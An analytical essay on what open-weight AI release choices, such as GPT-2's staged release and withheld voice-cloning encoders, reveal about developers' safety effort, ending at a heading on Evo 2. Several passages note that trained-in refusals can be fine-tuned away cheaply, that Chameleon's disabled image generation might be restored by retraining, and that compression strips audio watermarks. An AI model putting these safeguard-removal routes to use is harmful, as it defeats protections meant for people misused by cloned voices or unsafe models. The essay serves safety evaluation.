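# Withheld weights, staged release and licences: what release choices reveal about open-weight developers' investment in safety

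## How a release choice can be evidence of safety effort

A trained AI model consists largely of its weights, a large set of numbers adjusted during training until the model gives useful output. Whoever has the weights can run the model and alter it. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, whatever the licence terms and whether or not the developer also publishes the training data and code. Many people call such models "open source", but *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a guide by the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, points out that most frontier releases leave out the data and the training process. The usual alternative is hosted access, where the developer keeps the weights on its own computers and users send requests to the model.

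Developers have several options between releasing a model without restrictions and withholding it entirely. Some publish most of a model and hold a part back. Some use staged release, widening access by model size, group of users or form of access and deciding at each stage whether to go further, as OpenAI did with the language model GPT-2 in 2019. Others attach an acceptable-use licence, which forbids listed uses such as weapons development, or announce a release threshold, a level of dangerous capability or risk above which they say they will not publish weights.

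Developers often give safety as their reason for withholding weights, staging a release or attaching a licence, and sometimes it is. But a company that spends almost nothing on safety may also prefer to keep its weights, or may lose nothing by attaching a licence. Economists use the term revealed preference when they infer what people want from what they choose rather than what they say. Revealed safety investment is the safety effort that an observer infers in the same way, from what an AI developer did or gave up. Whether the inference works depends on how releasing weights differs from hosting a model and on what a careless developer would have done in the same position.

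### Why nobody can take weights back

A developer can release a closed model's weights at any time, but it cannot recall them afterwards. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) illustrates this with two OpenAI models. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, which it hosted, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. If a comparable flaw had turned up in gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than three million downloads a month when the paper was written, OpenAI could have taken down its own copy but not the copies others had already downloaded.

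A developer that hosts its model can also check who its customers are, look for patterns of abuse and close accounts. Once it publishes the weights, it has no central point from which to do any of this. Tse and colleagues list some substitutes, such as watching for abuse on comparable hosted models and scanning altered copies that people post publicly, but they accept that these don't replace most of the lost oversight.

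Safeguards that reduce misuse take two main forms. Some are filters and monitoring that run alongside the model, and a person running the model at home can leave them out. Others are refusals trained into the weights, which can be removed by fine-tuning, a short further round of training on new examples. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes safeguards on open-weight models as much easier to remove than those on closed ones, and adds that attackers may be able to study an open model to find weaknesses in similar closed models. Researchers have tried to build refusals that survive retraining, so far with limited success. According to the second update of the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples can reverse these techniques. Casper and colleagues give a slightly more favourable estimate, putting the best resistance that outside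 attackers have confirmed at several hundred training steps, but they note that even thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars.

The largest models need a great deal of computing power to run and retrain, so Tse and colleagues expect that mainly well-resourced groups will tamper directly with frontier models. But even one such group can post a copy with the safeguards removed for others to download.

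Releasing a model's weights changes how a developer should estimate residual risk, the risk that remains after safeguards. The developer can no longer include the filters, monitoring and option of withdrawal that it would have with a hosted model. It can include only safeguards that survive retraining by other people, so the estimate is less certain.

Marginal risk is the risk a release adds beyond what already available models make possible. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of a meeting at Columbia University, reports a definition with a wider baseline, which can be closed models or pre-existing technologies. It also summarises a six-step method for estimating marginal risk: specifying the threat, working out how much of that risk exists without open models, examining existing defences, showing what the published weights would add, assessing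 how hard it is to defend against the added risk, and stating the assumptions. The method comes from *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), which also warns against assuming that a closed release is the safe baseline, since the safeguards on hosted models fail too.

Marginal risk, the danger a model adds beyond that of models people can already download, affects what one can infer from a release choice. If a model adds none, releasing it does not show carelessness, and withholding it needs an explanation other than danger. A known weakness of this measure is that each release becomes part of the baseline for the next, so small increases can add up to a large one while each release looks acceptable.

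It is hard to treat withheld weights as evidence of safety effort because a developer can decide to release them at any time, whereas publication is permanent.

### When a choice separates careful developers from careless ones

A developer can say "we take safety seriously" just as easily whether or not it is true, and can abandon the statement without penalty. Game theorists call such statements cheap talk. They can still carry information when speaker and listener want the same thing, as when two people are trying to find each other in a crowd. But a developer's interests differ from its audience's, because it gains from a reputation for care whether or not it has earned one. Rosenstock (2023), in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, therefore argues that declarations of ethical intent cannot work as signals on their own. They would need a reliable connection to ethical behaviour,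 and to judge that connection, one has to ask how hard it is to send the signal without behaving ethically.

A costly signal is an action that reveals a developer's type because a developer of the other type would find it too expensive to copy. The idea goes back to the economist Michael Spence, whose *Job Market Signaling* (1973) gives the example of an employer who cannot see how productive applicants are. Less productive workers are worth 1 to the firm and more productive ones 2. Education adds nothing to their output in this model, but y units of it cost the more productive workers y/2 and the others y. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least y* units of education and 1 to everyone else. The less productive workers get no education if 1 > 2 − y*, and the more productive ones get y* units if 2 − y*/2 > 1. Both conditions hold only when y* is between 1 and 2. If y* is below 1, both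 groups get the education, and if it is above 2, neither does, so the employer cannot tell them apart in either case.

The same reasoning carries over to release choices. Suppose observers treat some choice, say a three-month delay, as a mark of safety effort. Some notation:

- B is the benefit to a developer of being believed. It might consist of customers who prefer a careful supplier, regulators who leave the company alone, or researchers who want to work there.
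- C(S) is what the choice costs a developer that invests in safety.
- C(N) is what the same choice costs a developer that does not.

The choice separates the two developers only if

B > C(S)

B < C(N)

If B is less than C(S), even the serious developer will not make the release choice. If B is greater than C(N), the careless developer will make it too, so observers learn nothing from it.

A release choice is therefore evidence of safety effort only if it is a greater burden for a developer that has invested little in safety than for one that has invested more. Lost downloads hurt both about equally, but only a company with a testing team can use a three-month delay to test its model. Likewise, a developer that has already run dangerous-capability tests only has to write up the results to publish them, while one that hasn't must either run the tests or make up the results. When the burden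 is the same for both developers, they behave alike, so the choice doesn't distinguish them, however large the burden is.

The size of a sacrifice is therefore a poor guide to safety effort. In Spence's example, the employer learns no more from a requirement of 1.9 than from one of 1.1, but good workers must give up more to meet it. Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, a paper on how states signal their intentions, states that a credible signal must be costly to a hypothetical dishonest sender but need not be costly to the honest one.

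Spence adds in a footnote that education may bring other returns, such as status, and that these belong on the benefit side. This matters a good deal for AI developers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that being believed is worth 10, and that delay costs a careful developer 6 and a careless one 14. Only the careful developer delays. But if keeping the weights private also brings in 5 from selling hosted access, the careless developer gains 15 for a cost of 14, so it delays too. Delay then no longer distinguishes the two developers, even if neither has lied.

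An action can be a signal even if no one intended it as one. Students in Spence's model may simply want an education, and CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* makes the same point about companies, which may also view the costs differently than a government does.

Spence's job market differs from AI in two ways, with opposite effects. An employer finds out after hiring how productive a worker is and corrects mistaken beliefs, but outsiders may never find out how much a developer spent on safety, so a mistaken reading can last for years. The second difference is that Spence's applicants are numerous and appear only occasionally, while the leading AI developers are few and release models repeatedly. These developers have reputations to lose, which makes their promises more credible than a one-time applicant's.

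### Four mechanisms that make a signal costly

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, applied this theory to AI in its 2023 brief *Decoding Intentions*. The brief distinguishes four mechanisms: tying hands, sunk costs, installment costs and reducible costs. This scheme comes from the political scientist Kai Quek's *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (2020), which classifies costs by whether the sender incurs them now or later and whether the amount depends on what the sender does afterwards.

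| Mechanism | When the developer pays | Does later conduct change the cost? | A release choice that uses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later | Yes, it pays only if it breaks its word | Announcing a release threshold |
| Sunk costs | Now | No | Running a worst-case fine-tuning test |
| Installment costs | Later | No | Keeping weights back during a staged release |
| Reducible costs | Now | Yes, it recovers some of the cost by following through | Filtering training data so that the weights are safer to publish |

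A release threshold constrains a developer only if somebody could notice a breach and penalise it. It also requires no sacrifice until the developer has a model near the threshold, so a company whose models are well behind can promise freely. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, study the same difficulty between states. An aggressive government can feign restraint until it has the advantage and then renege, unless the penalty exceeds what it stands to gain. They add that intentions change because people change their minds or are replaced. A company can replace its leadership faster than most states can, and a promise by one set of executives is weak evidence of what the next will do.

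In a worst-case fine-tuning test, a developer retrains its own model before release to estimate how dangerous the model could become if others retrained it. The developer pays for the staff and computing whatever it then decides about the release, but for a large company the cost is probably small. A careless developer may be deterred more by the prospect of written evidence against a launch it has already planned. Such tests seem to be rare. Casper and colleagues knew of only one frontier open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose developer had reported adversarial fine-tuning before release.

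Installment costs are incurred over time, such as the downloads a developer forgoes each month it restricts access. Z.AI's 2026 release of its model GLM-5.3 involved costs of this kind. According to Tse and colleagues, the company cited dual-use risks and let vetted security partners evaluate the model first. It then widened access and opened a hosted service, and published the weights once it had finished its safety evaluations. Z.AI staff co-wrote that account. Outsiders could observe the order of the steps, but could less easily tell whether anything in the evaluations could have stopped the company from publishing the weights.

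A closed model shows more clearly how much a delay can cost. Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT* reports that Anthropic had its chatbot Claude before OpenAI released ChatGPT and held it back, and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, later said this choice lost the company the lead in consumer AI. If that is right, the installments Anthropic paid by waiting were enormous, though nobody could have known so when the delay began. Quek points out another weakness of installments, which is that the sender may stop paying them, so an announced delay is weaker evidence than one that has already happened.

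Filtering dangerous material out of the training data is the clearest case of a reducible cost. The developer pays for it before training the model and recovers some of the money if it publishes the weights, because a model that never learned a dangerous skill needs fewer safeguards against misuse by the people who download it. A developer with no interest in safe publication recovers much less. Tse and colleagues rate filtering among the most durable defences available, since filtered models resist hostile retraining far better than models that developers patch afterwards. Casper and colleagues cite a filtering method that used less than 1% of the computing needed for training, although it also removed many harmless documents. They also note that a filtered model could still answer questions about biological threats when researchers gave it a textbook.

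In practice most signals combine several mechanisms, and a delay with a published test and a promise about the next model would combine three. In 2017, Quek tested whether observers respond to such costs as the theory suggests, using a sample of 1,707 American adults. Each read about a country that had threatened war over territory and attached a cost of 0, 2 or 10 to its threat, on a scale where 10 meant extremely costly, and then rated how likely the country was to carry out the threat. With sunk, tied-hands and installment costs, a cost of 2 was no more convincing than a cost of 0, and only a cost of 10 raised belief. Reducible costs raised it even at 2. Because these are ratings of threats between imaginary countries, they are evidence of what people find convincing, but little evidence of whether people are right. Still, they give some reason to expect that the public will disregard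 small sacrifices, including ones that a careless developer would have refused to make.

### How far a choice should move belief

An observer can ask how much more often careful developers make a release choice than careless ones do. This is more realistic than expecting the choice to separate the two groups perfectly, since developers do not divide cleanly into two types. Odds are convenient for this comparison. The observer starts with the odds that a developer invests seriously in safety, then multiplies them by the share of developers that do invest seriously who would make the choice, divided by the share of other developers who would.

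Suppose, using invented numbers, that an observer thinks 30% of developers invest seriously in safety. Suppose also that 60% of those developers make a certain release choice, and that 50% of the others do too. Among 1,000 developers, 180 that invest seriously and 350 that don't would make the choice. Learning that a company made it would raise the observer's estimate that the company invests seriously from 30% to about 34% (180 out of 530). The choice is weak evidence because developers that invest seriously are only 1.2 times as likely as the others to make it.

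If 40% of developers that invest in safety make a different choice and only 5% of the others do, the ratio is 8, the odds rise to 3.4, and the probability rises to about 77%. Fewer developers that invest in safety make this choice than the previous one, but it is far better evidence because so few other developers make it.

| Share of investors who make the choice | Share of others who make it | Ratio | Belief afterwards, from 30% |
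|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 50% | 1.2 | about 34% |
| 40% | 20% | 2 | about 46% |
| 40% | 5% | 8 | about 77% |

The result is very sensitive to the share of careless developers who would have done the same, which is the number outsiders know least about. If that share is 20% instead of 5%, belief reaches only about 46% (middle row of the table). Most disagreements over a particular release are about this share, even when the participants argue about the company's sincerity.

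Not making a release choice is usually weaker evidence about a developer's investment in safety than making it. If 40% of developers that invest in safety make the choice and 5% of other developers do, then learning that a developer did not make it lowers the probability that it invests in safety from 30% to about 21%. The drop is limited because most developers that invest in safety do not make the choice either.

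Weak signals can add up to a strong one if they are independent. Three independent choices with a likelihood ratio of 1.2 each would raise a 30% probability to about 43%. But release choices are seldom independent. A company that sells hosted access has a commercial reason to delay releasing its weights, hold back the largest version and write a restrictive licence, so an observer who multiplies the three ratios counts one motive three times.

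### Two ways to misread a withheld model

A company may make a sacrifice for reasons other than safety. Yoder finds this problem in diplomacy, where the receiver of a signal often cannot tell which issue motivated the sender, and a sender with something to hide has good reason to offer the flattering explanation. Similarly, a company may delay a model because it is unfinished, because lawyers are worried about the training data, or because it expects to earn more by hosting the model. In each case it can lose many downloads and much goodwill. The sacrifice shows that the company had a strong motive, but an observer still has to find out what it was. This is uncertain even in the Claude example, since the account of the motive comes from the company's chief executive.

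Withholding weights may be a replacement for safety work rather than a result of it. Suppose two developers both keep their weights private. One ran fine-tuning tests, found that retraining made the model dangerous and decided against publication. The other never ran any tests and avoided the question by hosting the model. From outside, the two look identical. A developer that hosts its model can filter requests and withdraw the model, so it has less need to build safeguards that survive retraining, which is the most difficult work. Hosted safeguards also take effort, and some companies do them thoroughly, but private weights do not show whether a particular company did. A developer that filtered its data, tested the model under attack and then published the weights may well have invested more in safety than a competitor that published nothing.

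Withholding weights also removes some of the evidence needed to judge a developer's safety effort. Independent researchers can retrain a published model to test the developer's safety claims, but for a private one they depend on the access the company grants. Brundage's *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment* argues that outsiders need confidence that a developer's statements about its risks and precautions are complete as well as accurate. That confidence is hard to provide because the supporting information may expose security measures, private data or trade secrets. Brundage suggests, among other measures, that neutral auditors confirm particular claims without revealing the information behind them. The value of that confirmation would depend largely on the auditor's access and independence.

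### Five questions for each case

These considerations lead to five questions that one can put to any release choice.

1. What did the developer give up? Revenue, downloads, time and standing among researchers all count, but only to the extent that a developer with little interest in safety would have refused to give them up.

2. What other motives explain the choice? A company that would have kept its weights anyway, to sell access or to avoid a lawsuit, has told observers almost nothing by keeping them. The stronger the commercial case for restraint, the closer the ratio comes to 1.

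3. How easily could the developer reverse it? Withheld weights can go out tomorrow, and a promise lasts as long as the penalty for breaking it. A cost already paid is safe from second thoughts.

4. What can an outsider check? Dates, licence terms and the presence or absence of a file are public. Test results are checkable if researchers have the method and enough access to repeat it, and a company's reasons hardly ever are.

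5. What safety work came with the choice? Tests, filtered data and safeguards are the effort itself, so they are more direct evidence than any sacrifice. They are most telling when the developer changed its release plans because of what it found.

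## OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 in 2019

On February 14, 2019, OpenAI, then a non-profit research laboratory in San Francisco, announced GPT-2, a language model trained to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages. Given a few lines, GPT-2 could often continue with a page of coherent prose. The largest version had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers that make up a model's weights. AI researchers at the time normally published a model along with the paper about it. OpenAI published a much smaller version and the code for generating text with it, but withheld the large model's weights, the training code and the dataset.

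In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI said it was withholding the full model because it feared people could use it to write misleading news articles, impersonate others, post abusive or fake content on social media, and produce spam and phishing. OpenAI called the decision an experiment and said it wasn't sure it was right. It acknowledged that other researchers could reproduce the model, but hoped to limit how many did so at first and give the field time to discuss how to handle such systems.

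OpenAI's staff had other reasons for the staged release. *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane's Oxford thesis based on 42 interviews with AI researchers, quotes a senior member of OpenAI under the pseudonym Cameron. Cameron recalled generating fake news about Brexit on a laptop in an airport and being alarmed at how good it was, but also described the decision as partly symbolic, a way to start changing publication habits before more dangerous models arrived. In January 2019, OpenAI's staff had also read a post in which Google researchers listed generating realistic long articles as an exciting application of their own model. They expected Google to publish in the usual way and wanted to frame the discussion first.

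### Four releases in nine months

| Date in 2019 | Size released | What OpenAI published with it |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | A paper and code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | Sample outputs from all four sizes and a simple detector |
| August | 774 million | A first report and a template agreement for sharing models |
| November | 1.5 billion | A better detector and an updated report |

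(OpenAI's early posts give the three smaller sizes as 117, 345 and 762 million.)

In its February announcement, OpenAI promised only to discuss its strategy again in six months and did not mention stages. As Shevlane points out, it looked at first as if the release might stay partial. OpenAI began using the term "staged release" in May, explaining that people would be able to study each model and its effects before the next one came out. The approach relies on larger models generally writing more coherent text, so that a small model can show how people use the technology without giving them the most capable version. OpenAI also made a marginal-risk argument, judging the May model safer than the largest one and already well within reach of many other developers.

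### Partners, detectors and monitoring

OpenAI gave four research groups access to the larger models. Researchers at Cornell University studied whether readers believed the models' text, and a terrorism research centre at the Middlebury Institute studied how extremists might use it. The University of Oregon worked on bias, and the University of Texas at Austin studied whether retraining GPT-2 made its output harder to detect.

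OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* reported that, in the first Cornell results, 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's news articles credible, against 83% for real New York Times articles, although a person had picked out some of the better GPT-2 samples. OpenAI wrote that such results made it more cautious about releasing language models, but it released the 774-million-parameter model in the same post.

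The Cornell team's second study used stories that no human had selected. OpenAI generated 300 stories with each of the three larger models, all from the first sentence of an article about the seizure of a North Korean cargo ship. Two hundred people per model each read one story and rated how believable, accurate and clear it was, and the researchers combined the ratings into a score from 1 to 10. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), OpenAI's main report on the release, gives average scores of 6.07 for the 355-million model, 6.72 for the 774-million model and 6.91 for the largest. The difference between the two largest models was not statistically significant. In its November announcement, *GPT-2 1.5B release*, OpenAI gave this small increase as a reason to publish the largest model.

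The comparison made the largest model's added risk look smaller because the baseline was a model that OpenAI had published three months earlier. Measured from the May model, the increase was 0.84 points. The survey did not include the February model. This is an example of the baseline problem with marginal risk, which is that the estimate depends on the model chosen for comparison.

The Middlebury researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist writing and found that it produced propaganda consistent with each ideology. Their work resembled the later worst-case fine-tuning test. OpenAI reported the result in November and published the largest model anyway.

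OpenAI did the detection work mostly in-house. Solaiman and colleagues describe a simple classifier that distinguished GPT-2's output from human text with 88% accuracy for the smallest model and 74% for the largest. Random guessing would be 50% accurate. When the researchers limited GPT-2 to the 40 most likely next words, which makes its text more predictable, the classifier's accuracy rose to 97% and 93%. Another method used GPT-2 itself as the detector and was 83% to 85% accurate, but this fell to 76% when the text came from a version of GPT-2 retrained on Amazon reviews. By November OpenAI had a detector that identified the largest model's output with about 95% accuracy.

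That was well short of the 99.9% to 99.99% accuracy that OpenAI had estimated in August a detector would need in real use. The bar is so high because people write most of the text online. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 posts are machine-written and that a detector errs 5% of the time on both kinds. It would flag 95 machine-written posts and 495 human ones, so about five out of six flagged posts would be false alarms.

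OpenAI also monitored websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation. It found people discussing misuse, but they seemed to know little about machine learning and showed no sign of writing code to carry it out. Solaiman and colleagues accept that this monitoring would probably miss governments and sophisticated criminals, and mention that several governments had experimented with GPT-2. The finding of minimal misuse is therefore reasonable evidence about amateurs but very little about anyone else.

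### The replication of August 2019

In August, after OpenAI released the 774-million-parameter model, two master's students at Brown University published their own 1.5-billion-parameter version of GPT-2. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues report in *OpenGPT-2* that the students had no previous experience in language modelling. They adapted the code of Grover, a similar model from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, and rebuilt the dataset by following links from Reddit. The computing would have cost about $50,000 at cloud prices, but Google provided it through a research programme. The copy performed about as well as the original on most standard tests.

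The students argued that withholding GPT-2 gave little protection because so many people could replicate it. They also argued that large models were the best tool for detecting machine-written text. *AI's Robin Hood* (Brook, 2025), a profile of Aaron Gokaslan, describes the project as an attempt to prove a point.

Others had decided not to publish. Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, had planned to release a replica but changed his mind after talking to researchers. By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and none of them had released a model of the largest size. But a single release is enough to make a model public. If ten groups can rebuild a model and each has a 10% chance of publishing it within a year, the chance that none of them does is about 35% (0.9^10). Shevlane adds that the field was badly organised to coordinate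 on withholding models. Nearly 500 organisations had papers at one large machine-learning conference in 2020, and more than half of such papers usually come from universities, which have little power to stop their researchers from publishing.

Withholding a model can delay public access only until someone else publishes an equivalent. OpenAI waited about nine months to release the full GPT-2 model, but a replica appeared after about six, so the last three months added almost no protection. OpenAI could not have known in advance when a replica would appear. Solaiman and colleagues write that before the announcement they were unsure whether or how quickly other laboratories would publish similar systems.

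By November other developers had released even larger models. OpenAI said it had kept to its plan anyway to give the field a test case of a complete staged release. The last few months of delay are therefore evidence that OpenAI was interested in publication norms, but hardly evidence that it was trying to keep a dangerous model out of circulation. The smallest GPT-2 has since become almost trivial to replicate. Willison (2024) describes a method for training it from scratch in 90 minutes for $20.

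### Publicity stunt or precedent?

Many researchers thought the delay was a way of getting attention, and some claimed OpenAI had no other reason to withhold the model. The day after the announcement, *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (Howard, 2019) summarised the academic reaction as largely negative. The machine-learning researcher Zachary Lipton, in an essay carried by Zeus News, called the work a normal step forward that any of tens of laboratories might have produced within a month or two, and asked what withholding it would achieve. He also thought OpenAI's concern might be genuine.

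OpenAI's handling of the press supports the critics. The Next Web's *Who’s afraid of OpenAI’s big bad text generator* describes how OpenAI briefed selected journalists under an embargo, so that their stories all appeared on the same day. The digital-rights group EFF reports that a few journalists had access to the full model before publication, and one researcher complained that he knew of no academics who had. A laboratory mainly worried about misuse would probably have gone to outside experts before reporters. The coverage may have slightly increased the risk, since OpenAI attributed early forum talk of misuse to media attention.

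But a sincere laboratory would probably have faced the same accusation. Shevlane points out that a new and powerful capability is grounds for both scientific credit and concern about risk, so a laboratory can hardly warn about its own model without appearing to boast. Lipton's forecast was also too pessimistic about delay. Several groups did build comparable models, but about six months passed before one published a full-size version.

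OpenAI's defenders reply that the delay set a norm and that the resulting research justified it. Both claims have some support. The Grover team held back its larger models for a time, and the company AI21 Labs limited the size of a model it released. *Staged release* became a standard term. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) treats it as an established method, though it also describes how the weights of the image model Stable Diffusion leaked 12 days into a staged release. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposes a neutral board to choose who gets early access, so that auditors need not fear losing it after an unflattering report. Thinking Machines has since proposed staging for its Inkling model. As for research, MIT Technology Review credited OpenAI's partners with quantifying threats that had previously been speculative.

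In March 2025, the same year it returned to open weights with gpt-oss, OpenAI described its approach to GPT-2 as an example of "outsized caution" from people who expected very powerful AI to arrive suddenly. *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Miles Brundage, who had worked on the release, disagreed. He said that no such expectation had motivated it, and that OpenAI had released the model in steps and shared lessons at each one. Brundage was defending his own work, but the published record supports him on the steps and the lessons. Even if the danger turned out to be small, that would not show that OpenAI was insincere in 2019.

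A desire for publicity explains OpenAI's February announcement much better than what it did afterwards. Most of the headlines came immediately, and a laboratory that wanted only headlines could have published the model in March without negotiating four research agreements or building detectors.

### GPT-2 and the five questions

1. OpenAI gave up little money, because it had no product based on GPT-2 to sell. It did lose goodwill among academics, which Cameron told Shevlane the staff had expected, and it spent staff time on the studies. In return it became much better known, and its February and November posts both ended by inviting readers to apply for jobs. The Next Web (2020) notes that in 2019 OpenAI also restructured as a "capped profit" company to attract funding. Fame was useful to such a company, although the timing doesn't prove that GPT-2 brought in any money. The initial delay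 may well have been profitable overall, and a laboratory with no interest in safety could have profited from it too.

2. The other motives were attention, recruitment and the wish to speak before Google did. The wish to change publication norms was a safety motive, but it concerned future models more than GPT-2.

3. OpenAI could have ended the delay on any day. In August it wrote that a partner's findings or misuse of the 774-million model might change its plan to publish the largest one, but it did not specify what result would be bad enough. Each size was permanently public once released, and the Brown students showed that outsiders could end the delay as well.

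4. Outsiders can check the dates, the model sizes, the sample outputs and the detector. They can't check the forum monitoring or OpenAI's conversations with governments. The partners were only partly independent, because the standard agreement required OpenAI's written approval before they published, though OpenAI could refuse only on safety grounds.

5. The safety work was substantial, and it is the best evidence that OpenAI invested in safety. There is less evidence that the work governed the release. Reassuring results made OpenAI more willing to publish, while the propaganda experiment and the shortcomings of the detectors did not visibly delay any of the four steps.

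## Models released with a part held back: speech, images and virus data

OpenAI delayed GPT-2 but eventually published all of it. Other developers publish a model, or a paper about it, and hold back the part they consider most dangerous. Some leave out a component, such as the one that copies a person's voice. Microsoft once took files down after people had misused them. The Arc Institute, a non-profit biology laboratory in California, kept virus data out of a model's training so that the weights would never reflect it. How a developer withholds something matters as well as what it withholds, because leaving out a file takes hardly any work, while filtering a training set means deciding what is dangerous before training starts.

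### Meta's Voicebox and Chameleon

In June 2023 Meta announced Voicebox, a model that generates speech in six languages. The Stack reported that it could imitate a voice from a two-second sample and did better than VALL-E, Microsoft's comparable model. *Voicebox*, the paper by Le, Vyas and colleagues, describes training the model to fill in missing stretches of speech using the surrounding audio and the text. Meta published the paper but not the model or its code. Its statement, which eeNews Europe reproduced, cited "the potential risks of misuse" and said that neither would be public "at this time".

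Voice cloning has criminal uses, such as scam calls and fake recordings, although The Independent noted that Meta did not point to specific harms. According to Laptop Mag's *You can’t use Meta‘s Voicebox AI*, Meta's safety work included a classifier that its researchers called highly effective at telling Voicebox's output from real speech. Without the model, outsiders couldn't generate new audio to test that claim.

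Commercial secrecy does not explain very well why Meta withheld Voicebox, because Meta had released its LLaMA language models to researchers four months earlier and had published Voicebox's method, from which a competitor could learn a lot. But SiliconANGLE (2023) points out that Microsoft had also withheld its voice model, VALL-E, because people could use it to simulate someone's voice. Withholding such a model was therefore probably the normal choice for any large firm with a reputation to protect, including one that spent little on safety. Meta lost downloads and the research others would have done with the model, but it kept the scientific credit.

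Meta held back less a year later, in June 2024, when it released two versions of its Chameleon model for research use only. Chameleon could take in and produce both text and images, but the released versions produced only text, which the newsletter *Claude 3.5 Sonnet is powerful, inexpensive, and speedy* (2024) describes as a safety measure. RTTNews reports that training the two versions took more than 5 million hours of GPU time.

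Chameleon's missing image generation may be easier to restore than it seems. Tom's Guide's *Meta just dropped an open source GPT-4o style model* describes Chameleon as fully token-based, meaning it converts images and text into the same kind of units and handles both with one network. Anyone with the weights therefore has much of what an image generator needs, and some retraining might restore the rest. Training a new version without image generation would have been more thorough, but Meta would have had to repeat much of the original computation.

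Image generators also attract copyright claims and produce embarrassing pictures, so a company with no particular concern about misuse could have disabled this one too. Meta could disable it without finding out how dangerous the images would have been.

### Kyutai's missing voice encoder

Kyutai, a non-profit laboratory in Paris, faced the same danger as Meta had with Voicebox but published much more. In May 2025 Kyutai (2025) promised access to its voice-cloning model "in a controlled way", and in July it released the weights of its text-to-speech model. This model reproduces a voice from a numerical description called an embedding, which a separate encoder computes from a ten-second recording. Kyutai withheld only the encoder, so that nobody could clone a voice without the speaker's consent, and supplied ready-made embeddings instead. It also invited people to donate their own voices.

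Kyutai had considered watermarking the audio instead, with a hidden signal marking it as synthetic. On the model card, Kyutai gives two reasons for rejecting this: people running an open model can easily switch the watermark off, and in early experiments, passing the audio through Kyutai's own compression software removed every watermark that existing speech models used. These experiments were a small piece of safety work, but they are more than Meta is known to have done for Chameleon's image output, and other researchers can repeat them.

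The marginal-risk case for withholding the encoder is weaker. Kyutai also released a smaller model that can clone voices. In Kyutai's test of how closely copies resembled the original speakers, this model scored 74.9% and the main one 80.9%. Kyutai reasoned that publishing the smaller model seemed safe because its score was in line with existing models such as CSM. But in another Kyutai comparison, on English news articles, CSM scored 82.5% and Kyutai's main model only 77.1%. On that measure, people could already make closer copies with CSM than they could have made with the withheld encoder. CSM made about twice as many word errors, though, so Kyutai's main model was still the better tool for making a convincing fake.

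The restriction lost most of its purpose after about six months. In January 2026 Kyutai released Pocket TTS, a model small enough to run on a laptop's main processor, and Kyutai's *Text-to-speech* page says users can clone a voice from any audio sample. Kyutai replaced the technical barrier with conditions of use. The *Pocket TTS* documentation forbids cloning without explicit and lawful consent. Users must log in and accept the conditions before downloading, but someone has posted a copy of the full model labelled "ungated". Kyutai also offers a version without cloning. The documentation lists projects that use Pocket TTS, including one that lets players talk to characters in the video game Hogwarts Legacy in their original voices, but doesn't mention whether the actors agreed.

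A company can omit the same component for commercial reasons. In 2026 the French company Mistral AI published Voxtral TTS, a speech model with 20 preset voices. vLLM's guide to running the model, *Voxtral 4B TTS 2603*, says the public weights lack the encoder needed for cloning. Slator's *Mistral Completes Voxtral Speech Stack With Launch of Text-to-Speech Model* reports that Mistral offers custom voices through its paid platform, and Mistral AI's *Voxtral 4B TTS 2603* page lists a non-commercial licence for the weights. An outsider who looked only at the files would see much the same gap in both companies' releases. Kyutai's explanation is easier to believe because Kyutai tested an alternative and later released cloning for free. That later release is hard to reconcile with its concern about consent, but it is evidence against a plan to sell the feature.

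### VibeVoice, withdrawn after eleven days

On August 25, 2025, Microsoft published VibeVoice, which can generate up to 90 minutes of conversation between four speakers. On September 5 it announced on its *VibeVoice* (2025) page that it had removed the text-to-speech code because people had used the tool "in ways inconsistent with the stated intent". It did not describe those uses.

Microsoft's withdrawal of VibeVoice was incomplete. It removed the code and disabled the online demonstration, but its page still links to the weights of the 1.5-billion-parameter version. At least one user had backed up the code by September 4. A larger version, which Microsoft's page does not list, was still available in August 2026 as Hugging Face's *VibeVoice-7B-hf (Transformers-compatible version)*.

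The current notice also omits an earlier condition. Microsoft (2025) had described the code's page as disabled "until we are confident", which implied that the code might return.

The withdrawal harmed Microsoft mainly through embarrassment. It shows that someone at the company was watching how people used the model and was willing to act, though fear of bad press could have led a less careful company to do the same. It also raises doubts about the review before release, because Microsoft had kept VALL-E private over voice imitation two years earlier and so had reason to expect this kind of misuse.

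Microsoft's next speech model, VibeVoice-Realtime, is better evidence because this time the company imposed the restriction before anyone could download the model. When it released the model in December 2025, it supplied the voices only as embeddings and asked anyone who wanted a custom voice to contact the team. This is close to Kyutai's design. Microsoft said it did this to reduce the risk of deepfakes and to make the speech start sooner, so safety may not have been decisive.

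### Evo 2 and the viruses left out of its training

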